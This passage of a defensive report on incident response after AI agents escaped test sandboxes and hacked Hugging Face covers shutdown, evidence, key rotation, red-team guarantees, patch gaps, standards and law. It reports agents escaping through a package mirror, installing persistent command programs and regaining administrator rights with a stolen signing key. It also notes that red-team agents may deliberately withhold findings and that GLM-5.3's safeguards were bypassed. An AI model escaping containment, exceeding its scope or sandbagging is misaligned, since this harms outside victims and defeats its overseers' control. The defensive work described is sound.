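Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. They should run it through the usual admission checks and test it on logs from an old attack or a practice exercise, to see whether it refuses to analyze them and whether it can handle the volume. Hugging Face used a compressed version of the model it ran, so a team may not need enough hardware for the full version.

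The forensic machine should have no internet access, because it will hold live secrets. The model also shouldn't be able to change systems or cancel accounts by itself, because the logs may contain prompt injections.

### Who may stop a run

Any on-call responder should be able to stop a test run without asking the team that owns it. Stopping one by mistake usually wastes some computing time, whereas waiting for permission may give an intruder several hours. Restarting should require approval from both the security team and someone outside the test team.

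Responders should first cut the run's network access and its connection to the model. An agent cannot plan further actions without the model, but programs it has already started may keep working. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a program that fetched new commands every five seconds. The shutdown also has to cover other machines the run has reached.

The shutdown controls should work even if the cluster's administrator accounts are compromised. Agents held such accounts at OpenAI on 19 July. A separate network control that disconnects a whole group of machines gives responders a fallback, and they should practise using it.

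Stopping one test may not stop every copy of the model. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads involving the affected model family. It then found another lightly used checkpoint running and shut it down on 29 July. A complete inventory of checkpoints would make it faster to find any that are still running.

### What evidence to keep

Before rebuilding anything, responders should save the logs, full transcripts, disks and, where possible, the contents of memory. They should also keep the package cache and any files the agent placed elsewhere. If saving something would leave an active intruder connected, they should contain the intrusion first.

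For an incident involving a model, investigators also need the exact checkpoint, its instructions, the surrounding software and the test settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They couldn't do this if the developer deleted the model. OpenAI instead moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and began replacing their encryption keys.

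The saved material should be stored where no agent can read it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and code for forging logins that earlier agents had left in the package cache. They used these to make themselves administrators again.

Companies may also have to keep internal messages and records of decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

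### Which keys to replace

Responders should close the intruder's way in before they issue new keys, or the intruder may steal those too. They should work from machines they know to be clean, in roughly this order:

1. **Signing keys.** Anyone who holds one can create new logins, so deleting false accounts is useless while it still works.
2. **Administrator accounts and tokens.** OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.
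3. **Cloud, network and monitoring credentials.** These include keys for automated build systems and private networks.
4. **Everything else the affected machines could read.** If the logs can't show whether the intruder read a secret, responders should assume it did.
5. **Other people's credentials.** Only their owners or the service that issued them can cancel these, so responders have to contact them quickly.

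### Whom to tell, and when

The deadlines below are suggestions for a response plan, and legal duties may require faster notice.

| When | Whom to tell |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of a serious alert | Security, safety and research staff, and the team that owns the run |
| Within an hour, if nobody has shown the alert to be false | An executive who can stop related work across the company |
| The same day | Any outside organisation whose systems, accounts or credentials appear in the evidence |
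| Within a day of finding a software flaw | The software's maker, through a private channel |
| As soon as investigators know who is affected | Customers and users, with instructions on what to replace |
| Within days | The public, if the incident reached outside systems or others need to check their own |

An organization should notify a possible victim even if it is not yet certain that it caused the incident. The notice should include times, network addresses, account names and fingerprints of suspicious files, so the recipient can search its own logs. A named contact on each side makes it easier to compare findings.

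Good logs can also show who has not been affected. noze reports that Hugging Face's network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. Without those records, the company might have had to treat the whole database as stolen.

Early public statements will contain mistakes. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that both companies revised their accounts as they learned more, and argues that the real failure would have been to do so silently. An organisation should date each correction and explain what changed, because others may already have acted on the earlier version.

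## Testing the defences and having them checked

Throughout the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test containers had no direct internet connection. Anyone checking for one would have found none, even while agents were using the internet through the package mirror. OpenAI needed a stronger guarantee, such as "no test job can reach the internet, directly or through another service", and someone to regularly try to prove it false.

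### Writing guarantees that can fail

A guarantee should specify an attacker and something that attacker cannot do, such as "An agent with administrator rights on its own virtual machine cannot change the network rules around it." One successful attempt would disprove that claim, whereas "The research cluster is secure" is too vague for a test to disprove.

| Guarantee | How to try to break it | When |
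|---|---|---|
| No test job can reach the internet, directly or through another service | From inside a job, try to make a machine outside receive something, using every service the job can reach | Daily, and after any change to the network or those services |
| No internal service gives a login token to a caller without an account | Ask each service for one | Daily, and after every upgrade |
| No employee can copy the weights alone | Have one authorised person try, without a second approval | Monthly, and after changes to the access software |
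| No server loads a model that nobody approved | Offer it a harmless model that is missing from the approval record | After every software change |
| A new administrator account that nobody requested pages someone within 30 minutes | Create one without warning the responders | Monthly, including nights and weekends |
| Responders can stop every run without using the cluster's own administrator accounts | Hold a drill | Quarterly |

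Each guarantee also needs an owner and an agreed response to failure. If the first guarantee fails, hacking tests should stop until someone has closed the route and repeated the test.

The US government published similar advice in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They also advise operators to attack their own controls before relying on them, check that their monitors work, and verify containment again before restarting after an incident. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the document the most detailed federal guidance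 so far on securing sandboxes for model tests.

### Why one test is not enough

OpenAI concluded from its own incident that establishing a guarantee once is not enough. Some gaps come from a single mistake, which a test after each change should catch. Others come from several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks, or from an unreported change at a vendor, and only a scheduled test will catch those.

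A defence can stop some attacks and still be insecure. On the day OpenAI's rebuilt mirror came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but agents still got out within 47 hours. Repeating known attacks confirms that a repair still works, but somebody also has to look for new attacks.

The interval between tests matters too. A weekly test has a 28% chance of falling within any given 47 hours (47 ÷ 168), whereas a daily test is certain to. But a daily test would have helped only if it could find the new flaw. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic checks every day and have skilled testers do a longer search every month and after any major change.

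Testers should run harmless checks on the real system, because a copy may lack the flaw they are looking for, such as the connection that Anthropic and its vendor each failed to close. They should use a copy for attacks that could cause damage.

In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and said the result supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating. Even without the proof, there is a practical case for continuous testing, because the software on a cluster changes all the time.

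### Using models as attackers

OpenAI plans to have its own models do much of this work. It is developing tools that regularly test the security of its research environments, including their configuration, supporting services and individual programs. It wants to move towards having agents run continuous *red-teaming* (staged attacks by the defenders) largely by themselves. This makes sense because the models that found flaws in the mirror could have found them for OpenAI first.

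Models can also test a defence plan on paper. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) recommends measures that the agency checked against attack plans written by AI. Checking a plan this way can't break anything, but it also can't find faults in the running system, such as a port that someone left open.

If a red-team agent finds nothing, the defences may be good or the agent may have missed something. Operators can estimate how much it misses by planting weaknesses and counting how many it finds. Suppose they plant 20 and the agent finds 16, or 80%. If it also finds 8 real weaknesses, the best estimate of the real total is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, so about two remain. With only 20 planted, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would leave between zero and six. The method also assumes that the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones, but they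 are probably easier.

An agent may also hold back deliberately, as Astra could when testers pushed it to. If it recognises planted weaknesses as a test, it may report all of them and still withhold a real one. A developer that uses a model to test the sandbox meant to contain that same model should therefore also use another company's model and some human testers.

A red-team agent can also act outside its assigned scope, like any other agent with hacking skills. The three US agencies advise using models for red-teaming only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. In practice, the agent should work on a copy of the system that holds no real credentials, behind a barrier that people have already tested.

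Finally, an operator that buys more automated searching should also budget for more repairs, because somebody has to fix what the agents find. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency response teams were under strain.

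### How long an operator has to patch

Operators have less and less time between the publication of a fix and the first attacks that exploit the flaw. Software projects often publish the corrected code before they ship the update, and anyone can study the correction to work out what was wrong. The period between the code's publication and the update reaching users is called the *patch gap*.

Ament, Edelman and Barry tested whether a freely downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could use this gap (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a 2026 summary from the research group Epoch AI). They gave it access to fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read a visitor's files as soon as a web page loaded. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that this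 worked on six releases.

Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the work. The model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw each time to escape the browser's sandbox. Firefox fixed that flaw on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

The $1,000 cost is within the budget RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, although an amateur would also need to build the test environment that Epoch's researchers supplied. Operators of AI servers have the same problem as Firefox users, because projects such as vLLM and Ray also develop their code in public. Operators can no longer safely wait for the monthly maintenance window to patch systems that strangers can reach.

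Defenders have more time to fix flaws that nobody has published, and capability results give a rough idea of how much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 and put it about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, within about seven months anyone will be able to use an open-weight model to exploit the flaws that the best closed models can exploit today, though other estimates are shorter.

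| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Barry | Scores on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three simulated networks, against Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Raschka | General benchmarks, not only cyber | 93 days |

The two middle rows come from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the last row comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

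Suppose a closed model that can exploit a new class of flaw comes out on 1 December. A seven-month lag would give operators until 1 July, and a 93-day lag until 4 March. If scanning their own systems takes 30 days and they keep another 30 in reserve, the shorter lag leaves 33 days for repairs.

A developer's own test cluster has no such lag, because the strongest model there is already inside the cluster and is often unreleased. The deadlines below are suggestions based on these figures, not an official standard.

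| System | Attacker to plan for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anything a model under test can reach | The developer's best model, today | Before the run starts |
| An internet-facing service with a published fix | An open-weight model that has read the fix | Within a day, or switch the feature off |
| An internal service with a published fix | The same, after breaking in elsewhere | Within a week |
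| Software with flaws that nobody has published | An open-weight model as good as today's best closed one | Scan within 30 days of a major new model, and repair serious flaws within the next 33 |

Even a one-day deadline is too slow for an attack that takes 12 hours, so these services also need the barriers behind them. If the corrected code is public but the update isn't out yet, an operator can build the program from that code or take the affected service off the network.

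### How the estimate could be wrong

The deadlines assume that the lag stays about the same, but AISI's figures suggest that it shrank between 2025 and July 2026. AISI thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since then. A single new release could still change it.

They also assume that attackers wait for open weights. A thief who steals a closed model does not have to wait, and neither does a state that trains its own strong model. Others may use prompts to get past a closed model's safeguards, though this seems harder than with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that did not work on protected Claude models. They published this on the website of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can repeat the test on the downloadable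 model.

Forecasts based on the trend can fail too. Someone relying on it would have expected exploitation skills like those of Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but the model appeared in April. Adding a lag of six to seven months would have put the arrival of similarly capable open models in about May or June 2027, but Fasano and colleagues judged that they had arrived by September 2026. Operators should therefore count the lag from the date a model demonstrates an ability, not from the forecast date.

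Other evidence suggests that the deadlines may be too strict for well-defended systems. The attack on Chrome failed even though it cost a hundred times as much as a successful attack on Firefox, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulated network. Epoch AI also found it unclear how much Mythos had improved the discovery of flaws in practice, as opposed to their exploitation. An operator could reasonably allow more time for a system that its own red team has repeatedly failed to break. But the defences of many AI servers are much closer to Firefox's than to Chrome's, or weaker than both.

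### Which standards an auditor could use

An outside auditor needs a standard to compare a site with, and there isn't a finished one for AI data centres, as Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge in their NIST draft. The Foundation for American Innovation found that operators either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What an auditor could check | Main gap |
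|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI overlays (COSAiS) | In development, one use at a time; voluntary | Whether the operator has the selected controls and settings | Operators may adopt as few as they like |
| SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's analysis | First public draft; comments closed on 25 September | Whether the operator has an answer to each of the 14 threats | No pass marks, and no coverage of buildings, power or staff |
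| SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues | First draft, written as an overlay on SP 800-53 | Physical facts, such as whether a weight enclave has a bandwidth limit | No figure for that limit |
| Key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026; voluntary | Records of drills, shutdown tests and red-teaming | Covers incidents during training and testing, not all of security |

COSAiS stands for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. Each overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one way of using AI. According to its project description, NIST planned to release the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Auditors can already use the catalogue, but they have to decide how each control applies to a network of accelerators, and two auditors might decide differently.

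Voluntary documents can become compulsory through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that federal contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 and that contracts could also require SP 800-239 once it is final. The firm adds that the draft makes security a shared responsibility of operators, customers and model owners but places more emphasis on operators.

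Auditors also lack shared terms for what goes wrong, so one company may count an escaped agent as an incident while another calls it a test result. The Foundation for American Innovation wants agreed terms for events such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and other AI systems on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

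A conventional audit is also limited because it describes a site only on the days of the visit. Guo and Tomlinson propose "verification by design", in which the site produces monitoring and compliance results continuously. This approach would suit the guarantees described earlier well. An auditor could ask for a year of results for each guarantee, including every failure and how long the repair took, and then break something to see whether the next test detects it.

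### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, explains what this involves. A signatory must state which attackers its security should stop, keep a register of every place the weights are stored, encrypt the weights, and guard against insider threats, including a model copying itself to outside systems. It must also test its security regularly, using outside reviewers if its own expertise falls short. If someone steals the weights, the company must send an initial report within five days of finding out.

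The code exempts a model from these security duties if a more capable one is available to download. With open models only three to seven months behind, the exemption could cover a closed model within a year of its release. The exemption is reasonable for protection against theft, since a thief could download something better. But it is a poor reason to relax the isolation of agents, because a model can still do damage from inside the network after a better one becomes public.

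California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights and use outside assessors. Developers choose their own level of security but must then follow their framework. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The duty to report incidents is narrower than Europe's. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, even if a foreign intelligence agency steals a company's best model.

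SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. This may turn out to be its most useful provision for security, because it lets a prosecutor test a developer's published claims.

### The European and US inquiries

The 2026 incidents may soon test the European rules. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. In August, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

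The companies may have a defence in the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers argue covers these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release, so the argument is somewhat persuasive in that case.

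The argument that the exemption applies is weaker for any model already on sale when the incident happened. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental break-out doesn't fit that description well. If the lawyers are right, the law would apply to finished products with their safeguards on, but not to the more dangerous tests in which developers switch those safeguards off.

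The US inquiry relies on consumer law, so it doesn't depend on whether a model was on the market. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from both companies, reportedly including documents about incidents and safeguards. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) said the agency was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under that power, a company with mediocre security may face more legal risk if it has described that security as excellent.

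### What outside assessors may see and publish

Regulators mostly get involved after something has gone wrong. Developers have recently begun to give some outside assessors ongoing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two rows below describe common commercial practice.

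| Check | What the assessor may see | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What six people with access similar to an employee's can see | Its own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
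| Certification audit | Policies, records and samples from the systems the client includes | Often only a certificate; customers may get the full report in confidence |
| Penetration test | The systems the contract lets testers attack, often for a few weeks | Usually nothing, because the client controls the report |

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

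The embedded groups also specialise in how AI models behave and what happens inside them, so they are well suited to judging whether an agent would leave its scope or whether a capability score reflects what the model can do. Finding out whether a foreign agency could take over the management network requires different skills. A penetration tester has them but typically visits briefly and cannot publish the results. A certification auditor may confirm that the company reviews access every quarter without ever trying to steal anything.

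A developer therefore needs more than one of these checks, and the people running them should share findings. For example, if METR learns from transcripts that agents keep probing a particular service, a penetration tester could then attack that service. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings and had METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour.

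### Why security claims remain hard to verify

Publishing a full list of failed tests would show attackers the weakest parts of the network, at least until someone repairs them. Some redaction is therefore legitimate, but readers can't distinguish a redaction that protects customers from one that protects the company's reputation. The caveats that Anthropic redacted from its August risk report, for example, could be trivial or serious.

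A lack of detected thefts is also weak evidence of good security, because capable attackers may not have tried or a theft may have gone unnoticed. An assessor can hire testers to imitate a criminal gang, but not a leading state's top-priority operation. Claims about SL4 and SL5 will therefore rest partly on judgement, however many audits a company passes.

The developer sets the scope of the check and usually pays for it or decides who may carry it out. A clean report on the office network gives readers no information about a vendor's test environment, where Anthropic's open connection was. A useful public report would at least specify the attackers the defences should stop, the systems the assessor did not examine, and the date of the last test.

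Developers could publish more without helping attackers. They could describe each guarantee in general terms and report how often they test it, how many times it failed in the past year, and how long the slowest repair took. If parts of an assessment must stay secret, the developer could publish a hash of the full document on the day the assessor signs it. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but a regulator or court that later obtained the assessment could use it to check that nobody had rewritten the document after an incident.
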